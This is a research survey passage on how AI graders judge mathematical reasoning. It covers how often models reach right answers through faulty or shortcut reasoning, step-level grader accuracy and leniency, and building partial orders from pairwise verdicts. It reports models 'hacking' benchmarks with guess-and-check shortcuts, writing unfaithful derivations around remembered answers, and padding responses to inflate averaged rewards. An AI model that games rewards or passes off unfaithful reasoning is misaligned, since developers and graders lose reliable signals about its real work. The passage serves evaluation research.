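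The same rule helps with errors made after the problem has been solved. Mang and colleagues show two solutions to a problem in which a point goes through the same three moves six times (reflect in the x-axis, shift up by 2, reflect in the y-axis) and ends at (−7, −1). The task is to find where it started. Two rounds return any point to its original position, so the answer is also (−7, −1). One model proved this and gave the answer, then made an arithmetic mistake in an unnecessary check. Another model mistook the three moves of a single round for three rounds, so it undid two rounds instead of six and got the right answer only because both numbers are even. Under the strict whole-text rule, the two solutions are equally incorrect, even though the first is clearly better.

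When a grader looks for missing steps, "follows" must mean that the text gives a reader enough to check the conclusion, and how much is enough depends on the reader. In strict logic, every right answer to a well-posed maths problem follows from the problem itself, as $28.75 follows from the haircut question. A grader using that sense would never find a gap and would have to pass a response that contained only the answer. Mang and colleagues are strict, and count it as a gap to divide by $x$ without first saying that $x$ is not zero, even if it turns out not to be. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, likewise told their judge, Anthropic's Claude, to treat skipped steps as flaws. A labeller with these instructions will push a policy towards spelling everything out, which may or may not be what the developers want.

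Whether a checked guess is good enough depends on the question. Mang and colleagues gave several models a problem that asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy

$$(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab$$

Claude Sonnet 4 found $a = \tfrac12, b = 1$ by trial, tried a few alternatives that failed, and correctly concluded that there was exactly one pair. Substitution proves that this pair works, which would have been enough if the problem had been to find any one pair. But the problem was to count all the pairs, and a few failed alternatives don't rule out the rest. A short argument would have done so, because the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means implies that the left side is never smaller than the right and that the two are equal only at that pair.

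*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an audit of science benchmarks by Alibaba researchers, uses a different standard. It calls a right answer "hacked" if the solution replaces an essential step with a shortcut. The researchers ask whether the shortcut replaces the step the problem was written to test, whether it bypasses the ability being tested, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions. Trying possible roots of an equation is acceptable if trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility, but recalling a formula and checking that it fits is not acceptable if the task was to derive it. A method that differs from the reference solution is not a hack if experts would accept it.

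This standard can reject a logically sound solution. In the paper's main example, a problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, listed the primes nearby, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the model searched numerically instead of using number theory, and they say the search only shows that a candidate fits. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so once one candidate matches, no other can. An exam designer might still object that the problem failed to test what it was meant to. But if a labeller is judging whether the reasoning is valid, the solution is correct, and marking it down would teach the reward model to prefer the textbook method over an easier one that works.

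Padding satisfies both definitions, since an irrelevant statement can still be true. It becomes a problem when graders combine step grades into a single score. If each valid step scores 1 and each invalid step scores 0, B averages 0, but adding eight true, irrelevant sentences raises its average to 0.8. Its minimum stays at 0 regardless of padding. When Ye and colleagues mixed averaged step scores into a policy's reward, its responses became longer and more repetitive. Taking the minimum has a different weakness, because every extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake, as in the example of the model with the unnecessary check.

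### Correct but not faithful

Both definitions concern the text on the page. Researchers use a separate term, faithfulness, for whether the written steps are the ones that actually produced the answer. A model that remembers an answer from its training data and then writes a flawless derivation has produced correct reasoning that is not faithful. B's reasoning is incorrect, but it could be faithful if the model really did work with a tip of $4.25 and then add incorrectly.

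The literature does not always distinguish faithfulness from correctness. Ye and colleagues review earlier studies of faithfulness, including some in which models' explanations omitted the cue that had influenced their answers and others in which models did not reliably use the steps they wrote. They then present their own audit, in which Claude reads solutions and looks for errors, as a direct measure of faithfulness, but this kind of audit measures correctness.

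Mang and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness. They made a model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers on one benchmark, the American competition AIME, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model therefore had some access to many answers before it wrote any steps. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model's written solution had jumped to it without justification, compared with 63% of problems where the reasoning was faulty in some other way.

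Mang and colleagues think that memorised answers are a likely cause, though they note that the link is only a correlation. Having the right answer somewhere in a list of 64 is also much weaker than knowing it. Still, the result suggests that some derivations are written around an answer the model already had. A labeller can penalise a visible jump but cannot see whether the model started from the answer. If the model fills in the jump with valid steps, the response deserves full marks for correctness however the model arrived at the answer.

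### How often right answers rest on faulty reasoning

Ranking correct answers by their reasoning is worth the effort only if that reasoning varies in quality. If nearly every correct answer came from sound steps, the labeller would mostly be comparing one sound solution with another.

Ye and colleagues measured how often right answers come with flawed reasoning, to motivate PROF (Process Consistency Filter), their method for choosing which responses to train a policy on. They took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and had Claude check the reasoning in those with right answers. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of them. In one, the model had to find a counterfeit among coins weighing 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, and it began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. The sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the result reveals little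 and doesn't support the deductions that follow. The model still correctly answered that the minimum is two weighings.

After ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers, the rate on test problems was only 8%. But the two audits used different problems, so they don't show how much of the drop came from training.

In the main study by Mang and colleagues, four people with training in advanced mathematics graded solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on final answers alone. They sorted the faulty reasoning behind right answers into six types, several of which can appear in one solution.

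| Type | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that it is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps from confused working to the correct expression | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, and it is | 18 |
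| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that does not affect the answer | 15 |

These differ a good deal in seriousness. Of the 131, 43 are coincidences and miracle steps, where the reasoning does not work. The 39 overgeneralisations and unverified assumptions are more like unfinished proofs, and a contestant short of time might use them on purpose. The remaining 49 are omissions and slips that did not harm the answer, although this group would include B, because the instructions classify errors that cancel out as outcome irrelevance.

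The more attempts a model gets at a problem, the more likely it is to reach the right answer by luck. With 1,024 tries at each AIME problem, the same model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of them, but on only 26.7% when counting only solutions that Gemini also judged sound. Many right answers collected by sampling heavily on hard problems are therefore likely to be flukes.

Ren and colleagues audited eleven much stronger models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They collected 3,528 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions written by experts. A panel of three AI judges, adjusted to match the labels of 21 specialists, decided which solutions were hacked. Counting both right and wrong answers, 28.3% of solutions were hacked on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam,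 compared with 2.2% on a separate set of textbook problems. Among right answers only, the share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which the researchers deliberately included as a weak model. The other nine models fell between 11% and 29%.

They call these rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks specialists had confirmed. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions specialists had passed, so the lowest rates could well be too high.

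One of their experiments suggests that the models mostly could not derive the hacked answers properly. They told three of the stronger models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest wording, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. If the models had been able to derive the hacked answers properly, the share of answers that were both right and properly derived should have risen, but it fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Under normal instructions, one model had stated that it was guessing: "I will bet on a small solution I missed".

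### Why the rates disagree

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), also from Alibaba, seems to contradict all this. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check models' solutions against known correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The number of right answers with invalid reasoning was "extremely low" for every model. But when the models had to say which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, 26.10% to 44.24% of their right verdicts came with a flawed explanation. The table compares the studies, with percentages for Mang and colleagues calculated from their annotators' counts.

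| Study | Models | Task | Judge | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Claude | 26.28% |
| Ye and colleagues | The same, after training on outcomes | Mathematics benchmarks | Claude | 8% |
| Mang and colleagues | Two trained 4B Qwen models | MATH-500 | People | 14% (44 of 316) |
| Mang and colleagues | The same | AIME 2024 | People | 41% (29 of 71) |
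| Mang and colleagues | The same | OlympiadBench | People | 53% (124 of 236) |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models | Competition and expert science | Three AI judges | 8.2% to 44.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Several | MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Extremely low" |
| Wang and colleagues | Three | Judging preferences | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.10% to 44.24% |

Wang and colleagues explain their own two results by the number of possible answers. A faulty argument rarely lands on the right number, but with only two options it will be right about half the time. A formula from Ye and colleagues makes this easier to examine. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a model reasons soundly, and assume that sound reasoning always gives the right answer. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that unsound reasoning gets there anyway. The chance of a right answer is $\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$, so the share of right answers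 that rest on faulty reasoning is

$$F = \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

If there are two options and the model reasons soundly half the time, $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5 and $F$ is 33%, in the middle of the range that Wang and colleagues report. The three models behind that range had accuracies of 82%, 80% and 65% on the same benchmark. This implies that their flawed explanations came with the right verdict 54%, 58% and 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

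The formula also shows why the share of right answers with faulty reasoning depends on more than the number of options. Set $\epsilon$ at 0.05, so that one unsound attempt in twenty succeeds. On easy problems, with $\alpha$ at 0.9, only about 0.6% of right answers have faulty reasoning. On hard ones, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the share is 31%, because there are fewer sound solutions, even though an unsound attempt is no more likely to succeed. This matches the results on AIME and OlympiadBench, where a blind guess has almost no chance but people found faulty reasoning behind two fifths or more of the right answers. The form of the answer still matters. PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, had the lowest rate of hacking in the audit by Ren and colleagues, at 16%, perhaps because formulas are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

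Neither explanation accounts for the gap on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and found almost no flaws. Mang and colleagues ran it on the right answers that their annotators had graded, and on MATH-500 it flagged 94 of 316 (30%), about twice as many as the annotators did. The two studies judged different models, and some in the newer study were far stronger, which would raise $\alpha$. The instructions also differed. Wang and colleagues had Gemini compare each solution with a correct one, while Mang and colleagues gave it a list of six kinds of flaw to look for, including unstated preconditions. With a stricter list, the judge flags more faults, and many of the extra ones rarely lead to a wrong answer.

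In the preference task, "faulty" has yet another meaning. Wang and colleagues counted an explanation as sound if its main points matched a human critic's. An explanation that gave a good reason the critic had not mentioned would count as faulty, so the 26.10% to 44.24% measures disagreement with people as well as bad reasoning. It is still concerning that this task is at the top of the range, because an AI labeller's job is to choose the better of two responses.

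The value of hybrid labelling depends on how often two right answers to the same problem differ in soundness. If a share $F$ of right answers is faulty and the faults fall at random, $2F(1-F)$ of the pairs differ. This is 39% of pairs when $F$ is 26.28%, 15% when it is 8%, and only about 1% when it is 0.5%. Ranking the right answers can therefore separate many pairs on hard problems but almost none on easy ones.

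Faulty reasoning is more common on some questions than others, though. Mang and colleagues found 32 questions that their model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. On questions like these, the correct set contains no response like A, so a labeller can only choose among versions of B.

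## How well AI graders find faulty steps

Any current model can detect that 15% of 25 is not 4.25, so a labeller should easily rank A above B. But responses like B, which reach the right answer through bad reasoning, are rare on grade-school problems. They are more common on hard problems, where the faults are also harder to find.

### Marking every step of an olympiad solution

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested 29 graders on very hard competition mathematics. They collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They failed a step if it was wrong, poorly justified or built on an earlier mistake, and passed 58% of the steps.

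A grader that approved every step would be right about 58% of them. Pandit and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good steps that the grader approves and the share of bad steps that it catches. Approving every step scores 50% on this measure. GPT-5 scored highest, at 86.5%.

They also report the harmonic mean of the two shares, which drops sharply if either share is low. The two averages are enough to recover the shares. If $A$ is the ordinary average and $F$ the harmonic mean, the shares are

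$$A \pm \sqrt{A(A-F)}$$

The table gives the result for four graders. The higher share is always the one for good steps.

| Grader | Balanced accuracy | Good steps approved | Bad steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 88.2% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weaker graders approved nearly every step, so their high approval rate on good steps doesn't show that they can tell good steps from faulty ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open graders, approved the step without comment.

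Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 92.9% of the good steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so a labeller that compares its own responses with another model's may favour its own. Gemini also caught the fewest errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 caught the fewest in Gemini's solutions too, so those errors may be harder to see.

These graders date from 2025. *FaithSieve* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 on proofs of 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. GPT-5.4 gave the right overall verdict on 88% of the proofs, and on 72% it correctly identified the first wrong step or reported that there was none. Splitting each proof into small units and adding evidence from formal proof checking raised these figures to 94% and 81%. However, GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models' mistakes are easier to catch, so GPT-5.4 might do worse on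 proofs by models as strong as itself.

Smaller, cheaper models can come fairly close to frontier models in grading proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared two frontier models with four smaller open ones on olympiad proofs that people had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models also changed their verdict more often when they judged the same proof again.

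Experts also disagree, at least about exact marks. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a standard measure that corrects for chance and penalises large gaps most. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the human marks that well.

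### Choices in the instructions

Graders can read responses singly, in pairs or in batches. A grader that sees one response at a time can't favour a response because of its place in the order, but its scores may not be comparable across problems. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compare proofs in pairs for this reason. A proof that looks heavy on computation may be the simplest one available for its problem, and comparing it with another proof of the same result shows whether that is so.

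Grading responses in pairs brings back position bias. If the grader gives scores, averaging over both orders cancels a fixed bonus for whichever response comes first. This works less well if the grader only names a winner, because when the bonus is larger than the real difference between the responses, whichever one comes first wins and the two verdicts contradict each other. The developer then knows that the verdict is unreliable, but not which response is better. A batch of nine responses has 362,880 possible orders, so a developer can only shuffle them and average over a few.

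Some evidence suggests that rating several solutions together helps AI graders find faulty steps. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to jointly rate possible locations of the first error in a batch of solutions, and trained a grader to maximise those ratings. On the ProcessBench benchmark, the trained grader scored 58.3 on grade-school problems and 39.8 on the hardest set, while the same Qwen model judging solutions one at a time scored 49.8 and 26.6. Gadetsky and colleagues credit the joint ratings, but they compared a trained grader with an untrained one, so the training itself may explain part of the gain. They also had to correct a problem with joint rating, which could give very high ratings when every solution in the batch was assigned the same error position, wherever the errors really were.

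Graders' accuracy also depends on the form of the verdict. Pandit and colleagues asked graders either to name the first wrong step or to judge every step, which also identifies the first error. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy at finding the first error from 52.5% to 66.1%, and GPT-5's from 70.6% to 76.7%. Weaker graders did not always improve, and Seed-OSS-36B's harmonic mean fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

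Going through a proof step by step seems to help a strong grader locate an error, but demanding strictness can make it reject steps that human markers accept. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts: one with few instructions, one with a points scheme and one that required strict checking of each step. The strict prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, because it led graders to reject sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a grader going line by line misses how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent gap.

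Graders can also work with a full solution and marking scheme, with only the final answer, or with neither, as in Naik and colleagues' study. An intermediate option is a short list of claims that any correct solution must establish. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote such lists for 150 problems, usually with about five claims each, and had a model check whether each response committed to them. Of the judges they tried, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a correlation of 0.64 with human annotations. They turn the verdicts into a score out of 10 and subtract more the earlier the first error comes, on the grounds that early errors spoil what follows. That makes less sense for responses that reached the correct answer despite the error.

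Most graders now reason before they score, and more reasoning usually helps. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its harmonic mean on individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. They found almost no improvement from taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B. They argue that checking a proof is sequential, so repeated quick judgements can't replace a careful reading.

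Voting works better if the readings differ. Naik and colleagues combined 12 judgements per proof, five from a general prompt and seven from specialised ones that checked, for example, whether the proof used theorems properly. They accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. On one dataset this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models.

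Using different models might bring a similar benefit. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders of research reports and coding work. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding, so one model could often catch what another missed. Mistakes on mathematics may overlap more.

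### Noticing a fault and locating it

A grader can correctly fail a response for the wrong reason. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured this using 450 solutions in which people had approved every step. They had a model rewrite one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it, and left the rest unchanged. In one test, three judges saw the altered step and everything before it. In another, they saw the whole solution and had to find the altered step.

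| Judge | Single step: caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: flagged | Whole solution: right step found | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 56–68% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When given the whole solution, the judges flagged about nine in ten altered solutions but located the fault in only 56% to 68%. They also flagged 40% to 55% of the solutions that had no fault, so many of their correct verdicts may have come from a general tendency to flag solutions. When grading single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faults but also marked nearly three in ten good steps as faulty, almost three times as many as either of the other judges.

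The same judges scored solutions with missing steps much too highly. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution, the judges still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4, seemingly because the remaining text read smoothly.

Some newer tests therefore look at the grader's reasons as well as its verdict. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a second model reads the grader's explanation and gives credit only if it identifies the error that the researchers planted. The grader gets no credit for pointing to a different error or saying only that the other answer is more accurate. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests graders on a different task, checking whether documents are current. It also scores them by their reasons, because a grader can easily flag a document for the wrong reason.

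### Missing an error and forgiving one

A grader's accuracy may be low because it misses the error, or because it detects the error but deducts hardly anything. These two failures need different remedies.

Naik and colleagues describe two common ways in which graders miss errors. A grader may restate the flawed argument and then accept it. It may also supply a missing justification and then approve the proof as if the justification had been there all along. The researchers use this second tendency in one of their prompts, which tells the grader to repair the proof and then fail the original if the repair was more than trivial.

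Small models could find most of the errors when prompted in enough different ways. Across 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120B correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with only 108 using the strictest single prompt. These prompts are not usable as graders by themselves, since some rejected more than a third of sound proofs.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives clear examples of forgiveness. Four models graded 224 exam answers by high-school students, on 14 problems. They were given the problem, a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme, and they reasoned before awarding points. The table shows how often their marks differed from the expert's by two points or more, for the students' answers and for a matching set written by language models.

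| Judge | Students' answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker who checked 50 of the students' answers was never off by that much. Grading models' answers is closer to a labeller's job, and the results in that column are better, but still poor for graders that could see the whole solution.

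In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labeled this a "Major Error" but awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. Gemini gave credit for later steps that would have been reasonable if the function had been right. In another case, Gemini flagged that a student had not proved a pattern in general and had added up a series incorrectly, but it awarded 10 points where the expert awarded 5.

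Those are two of four cases that Mao and colleagues chose as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is. A broader review covered all 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two points. In 26 of them, the issue was how heavily to penalise an error, often because Gemini gave too much credit for later work. In another 20, Gemini treated gaps in logic too lightly, and the other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. None involved a failure to recognise a valid alternative method, which a grader with a reference solution might be expected to miss.

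Adding a separate verification phase did not make grading more accurate. In tests by Mao and colleagues, it raised the share of students' answers that Gemini mis-scored by two points or more from 28.7% to 34.8%. Exact agreement also stayed below 40% when judges were given two marked answers to the same problem as examples. More verification makes sense when a grader has overlooked errors, but it does little when the grader has already noted them. In that case, the grader needs clearer rules about how many points to deduct.

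### Crediting bad steps and rejecting good ones

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that approving a bad step, which they call overcrediting, does more damage than rejecting a good one. Suppose a developer samples many responses, has a grader pass or fail each one, and picks one at random from those that pass. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are sound, $a$ the share of unsound responses that the grader passes, and $b$ the share of sound responses that it fails. With enough samples, the chance of picking a sound response is

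$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

If half the responses are sound and the grader passes all of them plus 30% of the unsound ones, a response that passes has a 77% chance of being sound. Sampling more responses can't raise that chance, because unsound responses keep passing at the same rate. If the grader instead fails 30% of the sound responses and all of the unsound ones, every response that passes is sound, and the developer only has to sample more to find one.

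Agrawal and colleagues prove the result for each kind of mistake separately. The contrast is weaker when a grader makes both kinds, because failing some sound responses leaves fewer of them among the responses that pass, alongside the unsound ones. With both error rates at 30%, the chance falls from 77% to 70%.

In reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight $\beta$ on drift from the original policy, the best policy multiplies the original probability of a step by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the step's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, overrating a step by 0.2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to the alternatives. Underrating a good step by 0.2 makes it less likely by the same factor, but there may be other sound ways to continue.

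AI graders approve too many faulty steps partly because of their training data. In the step labels that OpenAI released, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one incorrect step makes a whole solution incorrect. A grader trained on individual steps therefore sees mostly correct ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-PRM-7B, which was trained in the usual way, approved 95.4% of correct steps but caught only 30.7% of incorrect ones. This bias is common, but GenPRM-7B didn't show it. It caught 73.9% of the incorrect steps, but it also rejected nearly half the correct ones.

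Agrawal and colleagues reduced the bias by training with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of steps that continue the same text, instead of on a separate label for each step. This lowered the share of incorrect steps approved from 69.3% to 47.1%.

### Accepting wrong final answers

Hybrid labelling checks the final answer before the steps, and a mistake in that first check puts the response in the wrong set. Small judges tend to be too lenient here. In *SLMJury* (2026), between 60% and 65% of the errors by the three best small judges came from accepting an incorrect answer.

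*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with a program that extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to test whether it equals the reference answer. On 400 responses, a judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 59 (14.75%) that the program rejected, and rejected none that the program accepted. On 997 other responses, GPT-5.5 accepted 127 that the program rejected, and rejected one that the program accepted.

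The program was wrong more often than GPT-5.5. One of the researchers reviewed 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing either verdict and could settle 34. In 24 of those, either the program had failed to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form or the reference answer was faulty. In the other 10, GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted a response. Extrapolating these results to the whole sample gives an estimate that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 4.0% of the responses and the program misjudged about 8.7%.

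The four per cent figure is low because most of the responses in the sample were wrong and GPT-5.5 correctly rejected them. Of the 294 responses it accepted, about 40 should have failed, so a set of correct responses built from its verdicts would contain roughly one bad response in seven. In eight of the ten confirmed mistakes, GPT-5.5 credited the reasoning in a response that had stopped partway through and never gave a final answer. A program that first checked for a final answer would have prevented about 31 of the estimated 40 mistakes. These mistakes would also be rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers had set a length limit that cut many of the responses short.

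On competition problems whose answers are whole numbers, the two methods disagreed on only 2 of 299 responses. A program is enough for such problems, while formulas and answers in several parts need both a program and a judge. Neither method helps if the reference answer is wrong, because a labeller will then mark correct responses as incorrect. Wang and colleagues found ten defective reference answers in their set of 354 problems, including one that gave 4884 where the right answer was 49894.

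### Telling two correct responses apart

A grader that passes or fails each response can be accurate and still be of little use for ranking responses that reach the right answer. Suppose o4-mini grades two such responses, one sound and one with a broken step, and flags them at the rates Mittal and Arike measured on whole solutions, where it caught 94% of the broken ones. If its two verdicts are independent, it flags only the broken response in about 56% of pairs and only the sound one in 2%. In the remaining 42% it gives both the same verdict, usually because it flags both, so it can't rank them.

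When a grader ranks a sound solution A against a flawed solution B, missing a real error and imagining a false one do about equal harm. A and B tie if the grader overlooks B's errors, and they also tie if it spots B's errors but imagines one in A. The harm from leniency depends on whether the grader is equally lenient with both solutions. A grader that notices B's errors and gives it 9 out of 10 still ranks it below A with 10. Gemini 3 Pro filled in a student's missing algebra and gave 14 points out of 14, where the expert gave 9, so a complete solution could not score higher.

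Developers should also combine judges' votes differently depending on whether they want a ranking or reliable pass verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous vote made acceptances more trustworthy, while majority voting was better for ranking. Its best cheap judges matched frontier judges on pass-or-fail decisions at 1% to 10% of the cost, but that result doesn't show that they can rank two proofs that both pass.

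Some pairs of solutions are equally valid. Petrov and colleagues compare only proofs that reach the right answer and pass a completeness check, which was accurate on 93.5% of a sample of 200. They ask which proof is more concise, needs less computation or is easier to follow, and they count two proofs as equally concise if the difference is small. They do not treat either end of these scales as better for everyone, since an expert may want a short proof and a student a long one. A labeller that must pick a winner between two sound solutions will decide on qualities like these, so its instructions should allow ties.

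## From grades to a partial order

A labeller's grades leave some pairs of responses with a winner and others without one. To count as a ranking, even an incomplete one, the verdicts must form what mathematicians call a strict partial order, which has two rules:

1. No response beats itself.
2. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z.

Together, the rules also prevent two responses from beating each other, because each would then beat itself. They allow pairs with no winner, whereas a full ranking requires a winner in every pair and so puts all the responses in a single line.

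In a ranking with ties, if neither of two responses is above the other, they must share a rank. A partial order can also leave them unranked against each other. Suppose a teacher puts response A above response B but can't read a third response because it is in French. The French response is unranked against both, and A is still above B. If the French response had tied with both, A and B would have to tie too.

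### What "no preference" can mean

A pair of responses can lack a winner for three reasons. The two may have been judged equally good, though that judgement can be wrong. They may not be comparable, because each is better in its own way and nothing settles which way matters more, as might be true of a short proof and a longer one that is easier to follow. Or nobody may have judged the pair, in which case one response may be much better than the other.

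Making a small improvement to one proof helps distinguish these cases. If two proofs are equally good, fixing a typo in one should make it the better proof. If they are not comparable, the same fix probably won't make it better than the other. If nobody has judged them, we still won't know which is better after the fix.

Li and colleagues label two wrong answers "equal", which implies that C and D are equally good. But they leave the pair out of the loss because the labeller might rank it badly, and so treat it as unjudged. A real tie would need a separate term to pull the two scores together. Nothing in their account suggests that wrong answers are not comparable.

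For the haircut problem, the resulting order has A above B, and both above C and D. Two full rankings are consistent with it, one with C third and one with D third. If C and D were tied, both rankings would be wrong.

### Counting the usable pairs

Nine responses to a prompt form 36 pairs. If $m$ of the responses are correct, the number of pairs that the scheme can rank is

$$m(9-m) + \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

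The first term counts pairs with one correct and one wrong response, and the second counts pairs of correct responses.

| Correct responses | Ranked by final answer | Ranked by reasoning | Total ranked | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| 7 | 14 | 21 | 35 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The figures for reasoning are upper limits, because a pair of correct responses with the same score also has no winner. Such ties may be common when the labeller deducts 3 points regardless of the number of errors.

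On hard problems, nearly all the labels come from checking the final answer, and a problem that no response solves contributes no labels. On easy problems, nearly all of them come from comparing the reasoning. This is slightly unfortunate, because it means the labeller mostly compares reasoning on easy problems, where right answers with faulty reasoning are less common.

Memory limits reduce the count further. Li and colleagues could fit only five of a prompt's nine responses on each processor during training, and they don't say how they chose the five. If they chose at random and only one of the nine was correct, 44% of selections would contain no correct response and so no usable pair. If three were correct, about 5% would.

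### Verdicts that go in circles

Pairwise grading doesn't guarantee an order at all, because the labeller may score a response differently depending on what it is next to. Take another haircut response, F, which finds 10% of 25 (2.50), halves it to get the other 5% (1.25), and adds both to 25 to reach $28.75. F is as sound as A. A labeller could still give these invented scores:

| Pair | Scores | Winner |
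|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 10, B 7 | A |
| B and F | B 10, F 9 | B |
| F and A | F 10, A 9 | F |

The labeller spots the error in B's tip of 4.25 when comparing it with A's 3.75. F never works out 15% in one step, so when the labeller compares B with F, there is no figure to check the 4.25 against. The labeller misses the error and marks F down for its longer method. That same method looks thorough when the labeller compares F with A. Each verdict is understandable, but A beats B, B beats F and F beats A, which breaks the second rule of a partial order.

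A reward model can't reproduce this circle because it gives every response a single number. If it is trained on only these three pairs, it minimises the loss by giving all three responses the same score, which removes the correct verdict that A beats B.

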